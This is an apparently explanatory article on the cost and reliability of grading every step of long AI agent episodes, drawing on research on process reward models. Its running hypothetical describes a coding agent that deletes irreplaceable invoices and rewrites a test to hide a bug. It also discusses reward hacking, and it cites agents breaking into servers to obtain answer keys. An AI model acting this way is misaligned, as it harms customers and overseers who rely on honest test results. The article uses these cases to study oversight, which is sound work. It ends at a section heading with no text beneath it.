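# Cost and reliability of step-by-step grading for hours-long AI agent episodes

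## Step-by-step grading and why long episodes strain it

Step-by-step grading gives a separate mark to each action an AI agent takes. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor, so that it can act as well as write text. Developers use the marks to compare and train agents. The method was developed on mathematics problems that a model solved in about ten lines. Agents now work for hours and take thousands of actions on a single task, and it is an open question whether people or other language models can still mark every action.

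Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its billing software to a new database. The agent plans, edits files, runs the tests, reads the error messages, fixes what failed and repeats. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes roughly this loop for the Codex coding agent. After several hours and 3,000 actions, the agent stops with all the tests passing, but three of its actions were serious mistakes. At step 400, it misread a specification and began rounding amounts in a way that overcharges some customers. At step 1,400, it deleted the only copy of a folder of old invoices. At step 2,600, it rewrote a test that had caught the rounding error so that the test would pass.

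An episode is one attempt of this kind, from instruction to finish. Its trajectory is the written record of what the agent saw, thought and did, in order. A step is one action and the environment's response, such as a command that runs the tests and the output it returns. Outcome grading gives the final result a single mark, which here is a pass. Step grading, which researchers also call process supervision, gives each step its own mark. A perfect step grader would mark 2,997 of the steps here acceptable and three bad.

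Either people or machines can grade the steps. Developers train or prompt a process reward model to score individual steps, then use the scores as a reward or to choose between possible actions. "Machine grader" is the broader term for any automated step grader, including a general-purpose language model instructed to act as a judge.

### One reward for 3,000 steps

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The agent tries a task, a grader scores the attempt with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make actions from well-rewarded attempts more likely and actions from badly rewarded ones less likely. The algorithm needs a standard for what counts as well rewarded, because the agent learns nothing from passing a task it always passes.

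In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the standard is the agent's own other attempts. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as rapidly becoming the standard for training agents. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each episode *i* receives an "advantage", the number that sets the direction and strength of the adjustment:

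advantage of episode *i* = (reward of episode *i* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at the billing task and two pass. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73, and each failing attempt has an advantage of about −0.58.

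Under outcome grading, the algorithm applies that single number to every step the agent took in the episode. The rounding error, the deleted invoices and the doctored test all get +1.73, the same as the other 2,997 steps. Every step in a failing episode gets −0.58, including the good ones. *ProAS* (2026) calls this the "dilemma of uniform credit assignment". *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on the problem, describes a wrong tool call at turn 3 that receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

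Outcome grading can still teach an agent something, because training runs over many episodes. An action that tends to spoil the result appears more often in failures than in successes, so the adjustments against it add up over time. Zhang considers uniform credit workable for single answers to reasoning problems but much weaker for agents, because the signal about any one action weakens as the number of actions grows. Averaging over episodes helps only with mistakes that lower the final grade. Deleting the invoices had no effect on the tests, and rewriting the test improved the result, so no number of extra episodes would teach the agent to stop doing either.

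Step-by-step grading gives the training algorithm a score for each step in the episode. *DeepSeekMath* already included a version of this, in which a process reward model scores every reasoning step and the credit at any point is the sum of the normalised scores from there to the end. In the billing example, a low score at step 1,400 would reduce the credit for the deletion and the steps before it, but not for the later steps. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which generates practice tasks for agents, gives each turn its own reward so that training penalises a harmful action even in an episode that later succeeds. These methods depend on accurate scores, because a low score on a good step teaches the agent to avoid that step in particular.

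### From mathematics to agents

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) made the best-known early case for step grading. People marked the lines of model-written mathematics solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first wrong line. The dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions, or roughly eleven per solution. The team trained a process reward model on these marks and a second model on final results alone, then had each pick the best of many candidate solutions. The process reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems, well ahead of the second model. On recent school-level examinations in mathematics and science, it picked a correct solution for 72.9% of problems, compared with 63.8% for the second model.

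The two graders had learned from different sets of solutions, though a smaller controlled comparison also favoured step grades. An earlier study of grade-school problems, which Lightman and colleagues discuss, had found that step grades and final-answer grades worked about equally well. Lightman and colleagues also never trained the model that wrote the solutions against either grader. Their result therefore supports using step grades to choose between finished answers, but gives only indirect support for using them as a training reward.

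Their scoring method is suited to short solutions. The process reward model estimates the probability that each line is correct, and the score of a whole solution is the product of those probabilities. At 99.9% per step, a solution with eleven steps scores about 99%, while one with 3,000 steps scores about 5%.

Agents are also hard to grade for reasons unrelated to length. Someone working on a proof can cross out a bad line and go back, but an agent that has emailed the wrong person or deleted an essential file often cannot undo it. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason why step grading for agents needs its own tests. Grading also has to allow for legitimate exploration. The billing agent has never seen the old code, so it has to open files that turn out not to matter. *AgentProcessBench* allows for this by marking effective steps +1, harmful steps −1,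 and reasonable steps that bring little progress 0.

Most agent tasks can also be completed in many ways. Two competent engineers would move the billing software in different orders and with different tools, so there is no model solution to compare each step with. In *OSWorld-Pro*, a test of agents that operate desktop software, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each task into subgoals that could be checked separately and had people record whether each step advanced one.

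Steps also differ enormously in importance. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 22-minute episode of 98 actions in which the only two that mattered were the two that changed something in the outside world. In those two, the agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. A long record also doesn't always mean the task was demanding. Repeated failures can turn a task that needs twenty operations into one of eighty, which gives a step grader four times as much to mark.

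### What the final mark leaves out

The case for step grades gets stronger as episodes get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, found that in both training and evaluation, a single reward or pass/fail check is less informative for longer tasks, and researchers respond by grading individual steps. Some of the lost information is about progress. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent that fails at the first subgoal and one that fails at the ninth both score zero if neither produces the final file.

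More seriously, a good result doesn't show how the agent reached it or what goal it was pursuing. Someone who sees only that the billing tests pass can't tell whether the agent was trying to move the software or just to get the tests to pass. Agents with these two goals would behave alike for most of the episode, until step 2,600. Wang and colleagues expect this problem to grow as agents become more capable, and cite a security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into third-party servers to get the answer keys to a test.

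In presenting their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, argue that evaluators must examine the whole trajectory as well as the final outcome, partly to find out whether an agent took shortcuts. They also report that evaluators are struggling with the volume of these records. The episodes in which a final grade is least informative are therefore also the hardest to read. The tools for reading the records are fallible, the group adds, and need evaluation too.

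### How long the graded episodes are

Researchers have mostly studied step grading on episodes much shorter than the billing example. This work includes the datasets of Fan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, as well as *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which examines where agents go wrong in coding, command-line and biology tasks. *AgentHorizon* (2026) has longer episodes, but it tests how well machine judges assess a whole episode rather than each step.

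Agents in actual use run for much longer. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test in which a coding agent works with a simulated user, includes one episode of more than 1,000 steps. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, has described a run in which its K2.6 model spent 12 hours making a small language model run faster on a Mac. *Transect*, by Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, analysed an evaluation in which an agent had to answer an open research question and write the paper. The evaluation came from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave its agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

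| Source | Material | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Mathematics solutions, marked line by line by people | About 11 marks per solution |
| Fan and colleagues | 1,000 tool-use episodes, marked step by step by people | Averages of 2.7 to 15.8 steps, depending on task set and result |
| *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* | 2,518 episodes, studied for failures | Averages of 10 to 33 steps; longest 200 |
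| Wang and colleagues | Desktop episodes, marked step by step by people | Average 55 steps; longest 149 |
| *AgentHorizon* | Desktop episodes, judged as wholes | Median 121 steps; longest 358 |
| *SWE-INTERACT* | One of its longest coding episodes | Over 1,000 steps |
| Kimi | One coding run | Over 4,000 tool calls in 12 hours |
| OpenAI | One coding run | About 25 hours and 13 million tokens |
| Pilditch and colleagues | One research run | 554 tool calls by the lead agent; almost 13 million tokens |

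The rows use different units, so they can't be compared exactly. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a tool call is only roughly the same as a step. Even so, the billing episode is about 55 times as long as the average episode in *OSWorld-Pro* and 20 times as long as the longest. Claims about a 3,000-step episode are therefore extrapolated from measurements on tens of steps, or at most a few hundred.

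Step counts can also understate the problem. In the research run, the lead agent handed parts of the work to 79 sub-agents, which accounted for 89% of the tokens. A grader that marked only the lead agent's 554 tool calls would leave most of the work unexamined.

Step grading at these lengths must be affordable, reliable and hard to exploit. One round of comparison between eight attempts at the billing task would need 24,000 marks, and a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, would need 192,000. Reliability requires more than a high rate of correct marks. A grader that approved every step of the billing episode would be right 99.9% of the time but miss all three mistakes. One that caught all three but wrongly faulted one good step in a hundred would also raise about thirty false alarms, making the real mistakes hard to pick out. Exploitation becomes a risk once the marks serve as a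 reward, because training then pushes the agent towards whatever the grader scores highly. The agent may get better marks without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. In the billing example, it might go on rewriting tests and learn to describe each rewrite as routine maintenance.

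## What a grade on a single step can mean

Early in the billing episode, the agent searches the old code for a second place that stores customer addresses and finds none. One grader marks the search down because it changed nothing in the software. Another marks it up because it was a sensible check and ruled out a problem. Both grades could be right, because one measures whether the step changed the software and the other measures whether it was worth taking.

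Studies of step grading use at least five questions:

- Was the step correct, given what the agent knew at the time?
- Did it make progress towards finishing the task?
- How likely is the agent to succeed from here?
- Did the step contribute in the end, judging by the rest of the episode?
- Was it the root cause, the step that made a failed episode fail?

The answers can all take the form of a number between 0 and 1, which makes them easy to confuse.

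### How the questions differ

A grade on a single step can mean that the step is correct or that the steps after it are likely to succeed. Researchers in mathematics often used likely success as a stand-in for correctness. They had a model finish a solution several times from a given line, then labeled the line by how often the model reached the right answer. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that the model sometimes reached a right answer from a wrong line, or a wrong answer from a right one.

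Researchers trained process reward models on labels from several sources and tested how well each model found the first wrong line. On a score that combines accuracy on flawed and sound solutions, the model trained on 860,000 samples labelled by repeated completion scored 40.1. Training on a language model's judgements of the same samples raised the score to 46.5, and training on a smaller set of 264,000 human-marked samples raised it to 56.5. When the models picked the best of eight finished solutions, the order reversed, though the scores were within about a point of each other. Labels from repeated completion, which estimate future success, can therefore be adequate for choosing between answers but poor for finding mistakes.

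Progress can be defined through success, as the change a step makes:

progress of a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

Suppose the billing agent has finished its work and has a 95% chance of passing, then runs the same tests again. That rerun has a success score of 0.95 and a progress score of zero.

Zhang's survey of credit assignment defines a step's contribution as the difference in average reward between taking that step and taking some alternative from the same starting point. The result depends on which alternative the grader considers and how the agent would have continued. Measuring it directly means restoring the environment to its earlier state and running the rest of the task again. *PROVER*, the method in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), limits this work to a segment chosen by a machine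 judge. It runs the agent onward from the start and the end of the segment and compares the success rates.

A written record can't always replace such reruns. Suppose a hidden server setting determines which of two scripts the agent runs, and the chosen script always succeeds. If script A would have worked under either setting and script B only under the setting that selects it, choosing A helps on average. If the reverse is true, choosing A hurts. The record is the same in both cases. Zhang uses a small proof of this kind to show that text alone is not always enough to tell whether a step helped or harmed.

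The root-cause question applies only to failed episodes. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines the root-cause step as the earliest one where a correct action, followed by only correct steps, would have turned failure into success. Taken literally, that covers almost any mistake, since most episodes would succeed if every later step were correct. The paper's instructions to annotators are narrower, requiring that the mistake affected the result and that the agent didn't correct it later. Even with these instructions, trained annotators don't always agree on the step.

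### Four hard cases

The five questions give different answers for many ordinary steps.

| Step | Correct? | Progress? | Likely to succeed now? | Contributed in the end? | Root cause of a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search finds nothing but rules out an option | Yes | Yes, if knowledge counts | Little change | Yes, if the agent used the result | No |
| A code edit adds a feature and a bug | Partly | Both forwards and backwards | Depends on whether the agent will find the bug | Depends on whether it did | Only if the bug survived |
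| The agent keeps checking finished work | Yes | No | Very likely | No | Only if it used up the time |
| The agent makes an early mistake and later repairs it | No | No | Somewhat less likely | Usually not | Only if the repair cost too much |

After choosing a question for the grader, a developer still has to decide which steps count as a yes. *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) grades steps with a decision model, which answers yes/no questions with a probability instead of text. The model judged whether each step made progress in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, a text version of household chores, the instructions count opening an unsearched cupboard as progress if it could hold a needed object, even if it turns out to be empty. By contrast, in WebShop, an imitation online shop, a search counts only if the agent then opens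 a product from the results.

The wording also affected training. Fan, Zheng and colleagues tried a second version of the ALFWorld question that also gave credit for useful returns to known places. Partway through training, the agent completed 77.1% of tasks in unfamiliar rooms, compared with 82.9% under the original wording. Results in familiar rooms were almost the same, and each version had only one training run, so this is weak evidence about which wording is better.

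No single grade suits an edit that adds both a feature and a bug, because an average would hide the bug and a failing grade would hide the feature. Qi and colleagues avoid this problem when looking for errors by allowing several findings per step, each tied to the instruction or observation that the step contradicts. This helps someone debugging the agent, but a training algorithm still needs a rule for turning the findings into one number.

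Agents often repair their own mistakes. In 50 failed episodes, Qi and colleagues found 381 mistakes, or about eight per episode, but each episode had only one root cause. Of the other 331 mistakes, the agent later repaired 61.9%, 31.4% persisted to the end, and 6.6% stayed in place without affecting any later step. A grader should flag all 381 mistakes if its task is to find incorrect steps, but only 50 if its task is to find root causes.

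One of their examples, a 49-step episode, shows that the root cause can come after other mistakes. An airline customer wanted to change a booking and perhaps upgrade it for under $200. At step 13, the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. At step 25, it offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline required the same cabin class throughout a booking. The agent then spent much of the episode retrying payments for an upgrade that the rules did not allow. Annotators chose step 25 as the root cause because correcting the fee would have left the impossible plan in place.

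### The three-way label

*AgentProcessBench* grades each step +1 if it is effective, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is harmful, combining correctness and progress in one label. A step that finds and corrects an earlier error gets +1. A web request that fails because the page no longer exists gets 0, while repeating a failed action without a real change of approach gets −1.

The neutral mark lets an agent explore without penalty, but graders still have to decide which steps count as exploration. The billing agent's search for a second address store could get 0 as exploration or +1 because it reduced uncertainty. Fan and colleagues report that machine graders often confuse acceptable exploration with redundant attempts and with searches that must be exhaustive. They also found neutral steps the hardest to grade, partly because a step's usefulness may become clear only later.

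Other boundaries are conventions. Under the instructions for machine graders, an opening greeting from the agent gets +1, as does carrying out a user's specific request, even when the request departs from the overall objective. The label also doesn't show how serious an error is. Deleting the only copy of the old invoices and misquoting a figure that a later step relies on both get −1.

Fan and colleagues add an error-propagation rule. Every step that depends on an earlier error also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves to a part of the task that doesn't depend on it. Without this rule, competent work on a false premise, such as a well-written report based on invented figures, could receive a long run of positive marks.

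In a long episode, however, the rule can change the result a great deal. The billing agent misreads the rounding specification at step 400 and never corrects it. If the grader judges each step on its own, only three of the 3,000 steps are bad. Under the propagation rule, every later step that relies on the wrong amounts is also bad, and there might be fifty of those or two thousand. The grader has to trace which parts of the software use those amounts, and two graders who agree about step 400 could still disagree about hundreds of later steps. Lightman and colleagues' annotators avoided this problem by stopping at the first wrong line, but stopping at step 400 would leave 87% of the billing episode unmarked.

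To test the rule, Fan and colleagues used machine graders to help choose the best of eight attempts at questions from GAIA, a set of research tasks. Removing the rule lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 50.9% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode as the grader, and from 58.5% to 52.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. With DeepSeek-V3.2 outside its reasoning mode, removing the rule raised accuracy from 49.1% to 52.8%. The rule may help graders that can follow the chain of consequences and mislead those that can't. In training, though, a −1 on a competent step may discourage the agent from taking that step even when the premise is sound.

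The instructions also conflict. Graders must judge each step only on what the agent knew at that point, but they may give an incorrect statement 0 if nothing later relies on it, which they can't check without reading ahead.

### What counts as one step

The number of grades an episode needs depends on the unit being graded. Zhang lists methods that assign credit to single tokens, to longer segments of text and to whole turns, where a turn is one complete response from the model and what comes back. In one set of coding tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, so grading every token would take roughly 2,000 times as many grades as grading every turn. The unit also changes what a grade means. Few tokens are correct or incorrect by themselves, while a turn can contain several tool calls, one harmful and the others useful.

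What counts as a step often depends on the software that recorded the episode. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for annotating agent records in six common formats. One format stores only messages. Others separate model calls from tool calls and nest a sub-agent's work inside the request that started it. The tool converts them all into ordered lists of steps, but it can generally offer only the level of detail that the format preserved. Where a step contains smaller ones, the tool leaves the larger step unselected so that annotators don't mark the same work twice. On 40 recorded runs, it recovered the same 235 cycles of thought, action and response that an earlier team had separated by hand.

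The choice of what counts as a step can reverse a grade. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a coordinating agent sent questions to two sub-agents to find out which character actor owned a particular radio station. The final answer was right, but the individual cycles included eight wasted searches and a faulty check. The coordinator sensibly asked whether the man it had found was an actor, and the sub-agent answered yes even though its own reasoning had identified him as a software engineer. The request earns a good mark and the cycle that answered it earns a bad one. An annotator who could give only one mark for the whole exchange would have to choose between them.

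Subgoals are the coarsest unit. Ten subgoals would reduce the billing episode from 3,000 marks to ten, and a grader might check several of them by inspecting the software. But each mark would cover 300 steps on average, and a training algorithm would again treat the good and bad steps within a subgoal alike. All ten could also pass despite the deletion of the old invoices, unless keeping those invoices was a subgoal.

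### Grading before and after the outcome

A grading method must also specify how much of the episode the grader sees: only the part up to the step (prefix grading) or the whole episode (hindsight grading). In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied this separately from the question the grader answers, so their results show which combinations work.

The grading used two questions. The success question was how likely the agent was to complete the task within its remaining steps after taking this action. The contribution question was whether the action had been useful in reaching the goal. Under the instructions for the contribution question, later failure didn't erase earlier progress, and later success didn't make a needless detour useful. The graders never saw a success or failure label, although a complete episode can make the result obvious.

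Liu and colleagues tested six models as graders on 462 recorded ALFWorld episodes. Every episode included at least one milestone, meaning an action that completed a subgoal, and at least one action with no effect. The main grader was Jev, the commercial decision model that Fan, Zheng and colleagues also used. Given the whole episode, Jev scored milestones 0.36 higher than no-effect actions on the contribution question, but only 0.05 higher on the success question. The other five models also separated the two kinds of action better on the contribution question.

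The gap is small because the success question has the same answer at every step once the grader can see how the episode ended. Thirty success grades on a finished episode therefore add little to a single grade on the outcome.

Hindsight helps in judging what a step contributed, because that often depends on what follows. In one episode, an agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the cold mug away first, then took it out, heated it in the microwave and put it back. Jev scored the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20 when given only the prefix. When given the whole episode, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. This correction was incomplete, because the premature placement still scored higher than taking the mug back out, which got 0.50.

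Jev made the same mistake when it chose the actions itself. It completed 70.8% of tasks with two independent subgoals but only 14.7% of those where one subgoal had to come first. Liu and colleagues looked at moments when the agent could put an object down before cleaning, heating or cooling it as the task required. Jev gave the required work a probability of 14.6%, which rose to 77.6% when they removed the placement from the goal. Jev could therefore identify the necessary step, but it favored the easier one when the goal included both. A grader with hindsight doesn't have to anticipate that problem, because it can see what happened.

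Liu and colleagues then used Jev's grades to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. They added half of each score's distance from the group average to the GRPO advantage described in the previous section, so a gap of 0.36 between two actions' scores became 0.18 in the training signal, and a gap of 0.05 became 0.025.

| Training signal | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
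| Outcome reward alone | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Outcome plus prefix grades, success question | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Outcome plus prefix grades, contribution question | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Outcome plus hindsight grades, success question | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Outcome plus hindsight grades, contribution question | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Asking the contribution question with hindsight gave the best result in both environments. Asking the success question with hindsight helped on WebShop, but on ALFWorld it did worse than using no step grades. The advantage of the best combination was largest on ALFWorld tasks with a required order, where the agent completed 86.8%, at least 6.9 percentage points more than with any other kind of step grade.

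The comparison among the four kinds of step grade is more reliable than the comparison with outcome reward, because Liu and colleagues took the outcome-only figures from an earlier paper. The outcome-only baseline completed 66.3% of ALFWorld tasks when Fan, Zheng and colleagues ran it themselves with a different evaluation. The lead of about four points over prefix grading on ALFWorld is also modest, because results for the same trained agent varied by about three points between evaluations.

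Fan, Zheng and colleagues provide separate support for hindsight grading. They told Jev how each episode had ended and had it judge every step's progress, which raised success from 66.3% to 90.0% on ALFWorld and from 59.1% to 72.2% on WebShop. Comparing the scores of all steps with one another caused a problem on WebShop. Before training, the agent usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored 0.08 on average and searches 0.46. The agent therefore learned to browse more and buy less, although it couldn't finish a task without buying something. The researchers fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches.

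All these episodes are short. Liu and colleagues allowed at most 30 actions in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, and Fan, Zheng and colleagues allowed 50 and 15. The billing episode is 100 times as long as the longest episode Liu and colleagues graded. They name software engineering as a setting where nobody yet knows whether combining hindsight with the contribution question still works.

### What hindsight demands of a long episode

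A hindsight grade is available only after the episode ends. This is acceptable for training, which uses finished attempts anyway, but it can't help someone stop the billing agent before it deletes the invoices at step 1,400.

The grader also has to read much more. Liu and colleagues sent a separate request for each action, with the whole episode attached. The grader therefore reads 900 steps in total for 30 actions, and would read nine million for 3,000 actions, about twice as many as prefix grading with separate requests. Fan, Zheng and colleagues put up to 24 questions in each request, which would reduce the total to 375,000. In ALFWorld they also cut every observation to 400 characters. That may be enough to describe a kitchen, but the same cut could easily remove the one line of test output that reveals a bug.

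A compromise is to wait for only part of what follows an action. In a further test on 167 episodes, Liu and colleagues found that actions moved an average of 1.95 places in Jev's ranking when it was shown only their immediate results, compared with 3.30 when it was shown the full episode. A larger move doesn't necessarily mean a better grade. After Jev was shown the immediate result of putting the cold mug away, its grade for that mistake rose from 0.79 to 0.90. In the billing episode, the misreading at step 400 might not become obvious until the agent rewrites the test at step 2,600, so a useful delay could be thousands of steps long.

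A contribution grade can miss some mistakes even if the grader waits before assigning it. If the goal is defined as passing tests, the grader could reward the rewritten test and overlook the deleted invoices, just as outcome grading could. A correctness grader could mark both steps as wrong when they happened, provided it had evidence that the test was valid and that the folder held the only copy of the invoices.

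Whether it is feasible to grade 3,000 steps therefore depends on whether the grades measure each step's correctness or its contribution to the outcome. To judge correctness, a grader has to find the relevant instructions and evidence in the record so far, and it can grade a step while there is still time to intervene. To judge contribution, it needs the finished episode and some way to connect events that may be thousands of steps apart. Measuring contribution by experiment also requires restoring the environment and running the agent again.

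## What it costs to grade every step

Wang and colleagues needed more than 5,000 hours of human work to grade 305 desktop episodes, which averaged 55 steps each. A language model can grade one of those episodes for 3 to 82 cents, though it makes more mistakes. Neither figure can simply be scaled up to an episode of 3,000 steps, because people may need more or less time per step as the record grows, and the price of model grading depends mainly on how much of the record the model rereads for each step.

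### Eighteen minutes per step

The procedure in *OSWorld-Pro* was deliberately slow. A contractor first removed tasks with unclear goals and corrected the subgoals that a language model had drafted, about nine per task. An annotator then went through the whole episode and answered four questions about each step: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was still achievable in the environment, whether the step made progress towards it, and whether the step completed it. Rechecking finished work counted as progress only if the check revealed a problem that changed what the agent did next.

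Grading every step took an annotator between 5 and 20 hours per task. Wang and colleagues paired each annotator with an experienced reviewer, but found that reviewers struggled to give thorough feedback on such long work. They therefore had the reviewer grade the entire episode without seeing the annotator's labels, then compare the two sets. If the sets disagreed on more than 5% of the steps, the task went back for rework.

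The finished dataset has 67,264 labels, four for each of about 16,800 steps. If the 5,000 hours cover both people's work, as they appear to, each step took about 18 minutes and each episode about 16 hours. The work took 25 annotators and reviewers. Annotators needed a university degree and at least six months' experience with this kind of work, had to pass a Linux test, and weren't allowed to use language models.

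The labels were consistent. Kappa between annotators and reviewers was 0.99 for the targeted subgoal, 0.94 for completion, 0.87 for progress and 0.85 for feasibility.

### Why other teams needed less time

Other teams have graded agent records much faster. In *TRAIL* (2025), Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues had four people with software engineering experience look for errors in 148 records. The records came from GAIA, the research tasks mentioned earlier, and SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in public software projects. A first reading took 30 minutes for a GAIA record and 40 minutes for a SWE-bench record. Machine-learning researchers then checked the work in four rounds, which raised the totals to about 110 and 120 minutes.

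Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, report 20 minutes per episode for customer-service agents and 30 minutes for data-science agents.

| Source | What people did | Time per episode | Average length | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Answered four questions about every step, twice over | About 16 hours | 55 steps | 18 minutes |
| Deshpande and colleagues, GAIA | Read every entry and described the errors | 30 minutes, or 110 with checks | 8 entries | 3.6 minutes, or 13 with checks |
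| Deshpande and colleagues, SWE-bench | Read every entry and described the errors | 40 minutes, or 120 with checks | 33 entries | 1.2 minutes, or 3.7 with checks |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Checked errors that a machine had already flagged | 20 to 30 minutes | Varies | Not every step graded |

The two teams gave their annotators different tasks. Wang and colleagues' annotators had to give an answer for every step, including the thousands where nothing went wrong. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators read everything but wrote something down only when they found an error, which happened in about 29% of entries. An entry is a single call to a model or a tool, so it can be smaller than a step. Deshpande and colleagues' annotators also didn't check outside information. If an agent said that a web page supported its answer, they didn't open the page, and the researchers note that doing so would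 have taken longer.

Pisupati and colleagues asked even less of their annotators, who only had to decide whether the steps that machine judges had flagged as wrong were flagged correctly. They didn't review episodes with no flags. This method efficiently measures how often a machine grader raises false alarms, but it can't show how many mistakes the grader missed. If no judge had flagged the deletion of the invoices in the billing episode, the annotators wouldn't have reviewed it.

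Their figures also show that the number of steps is a poor guide to how long grading takes. The data-science episodes typically had fewer steps than the customer-service ones but took 50% longer to grade, because the agent wrote more at each step and the work was harder to follow. Pisupati and colleagues point out that annotating a SWE-bench episode takes about two hours, while an experienced engineer would need about one hour to do the task.

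Teams with larger collections have looked for faster methods. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding episodes, with more than 63,000 steps in total, and describes manual annotation alone as "prohibitively expensive" at that scale. At Wang and colleagues' rate, manual annotation would have taken about 19,000 hours. Instead, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels and cited its evidence, and two people read each episode and decided the final labels.

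Human grading takes less time when graders judge whole episodes instead of every step, but it is still slow. In *OSReward* (2026), three people independently judged only whether each desktop, web or mobile episode had passed or failed. This took about 800 hours, including a review of disagreements and a further check of the hardest cases.

### From 55 steps to 3,000

If the time per step stayed the same, grading the billing episode would take about 900 hours at Wang and colleagues' rate, or more than five months of full-time work. At the rates in *TRAIL*, a first reading would take between 60 and 180 hours, and the four rounds of checks would bring the total to between 180 and 660 hours. Deshpande and colleagues paid annotators $12.66 per record, so a first reading of 3,000 steps would cost roughly $1,200 to $4,600. These estimates are all extrapolated from episodes that averaged between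 8 and 55 steps.

Grading every step of eight attempts at the billing task would take people between 480 and 7,200 hours, and training requires many more attempts. In the household and shopping experiments described in the previous section, Liu and colleagues used 150 rounds of training with 16 tasks per round and eight attempts per task, or 19,200 episodes. If each episode had 3,000 steps, grading them all would take between 1.2 million and 17 million hours. The upper figure is a year's work for more than 8,000 people. A developer might train on far fewer episodes of this length, but grading even 1,000 would take at least 60,000 hours.

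The delay would be as serious as the expense. In reinforcement learning the agent changes after every round and produces new episodes, so training would have to stop each time until people had graded them. People can instead grade a fixed collection once, and developers can use those grades to train or test a machine grader, as Lightman and colleagues did with PRM800K.

The time per step may fall in longer episodes, because an annotator learns the task and its rules only once and gets through the fortieth failed retry faster than the first. The averages in *TRAIL* fit this pattern, with 3.6 minutes per entry on the short GAIA records and 1.2 minutes on the longer SWE-bench ones. If total time rises linearly with the number of entries, these averages imply about 27 minutes to get started plus 25 seconds per entry, so 3,000 entries would take only 21 hours. But this estimate rests on two averages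 from different kinds of task, done by different agents, so it mostly shows how uncertain the extrapolation is.

Later steps will probably also take longer to grade. To see what is wrong with the rewritten test at step 2,600, an annotator has to know why the test was there and what the specification said at step 400. Someone who read step 400 three months ago will probably have to look it up. Dividing the episode among ten people wouldn't solve this, because the last person would need to understand 2,700 steps that other people had graded.

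A small effect of this kind would not show up in the existing data. Suppose every ten earlier steps add one second to the time needed for the next. That adds about two and a half minutes over 55 steps, which nobody would notice in a 16-hour job, but 125 hours over 3,000 steps. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to record how long annotators spend on early and late steps of the same long episode. Wang, Deshpande and Pisupati and their colleagues give times only for whole episodes.

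### Three designs for a machine judge

Human grading is expensive, so Wang and colleagues used language models as judges instead and tried three main ways of showing them an episode.

The first design checked every combination of step and subgoal separately. For each one, the model saw one screenshot, with the agent's reasoning and action, and answered whether the agent was working on that subgoal. If so, further requests covered feasibility, progress and completion. An average episode has 55 steps and nine subgoals, so the first question alone takes about 500 requests. The requests can all run at the same time, but the model sees each step without its history, so it can't tell whether the agent has already finished the subgoal or is opening the same menu for the fifth time.

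Next, they sent one request per step, in order, each listing the subgoals the judge had assigned to earlier steps. This relied on the dataset's rule that an agent can only continue with its current subgoal or move on to the next. It cut requests from 500 to 55, but each had to wait for the one before it. At ten seconds each, 3,000 requests in a row would take more than eight hours. An early mistake about the current subgoal could also mislead the judge about later steps.

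Finally, they put the entire episode into a single request and asked for a label for every step. They did this because the judge had already been reusing information from its earlier requests. The judge can see later events when it grades an earlier step, so this is a form of hindsight grading. The drawback is request size, since the longest requests contained well over a hundred screenshots and came to about 500 megabytes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted them, while Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or text length.

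A request for 3,000 steps would be about twenty times as large as the largest of these. Text-only records can also exceed a model's input limit. The SWE-bench records in *TRAIL* averaged more than 600,000 tokens in raw form, and three of the eight models that Deshpande and colleagues tested in 2025 couldn't accept them. Newer models accept more, but a developer who wants to grade 3,000 steps will probably have to split the episode across several requests. The judge could then miss a connection between step 400 and step 2,600 because they are in separate requests.

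### What the reading costs

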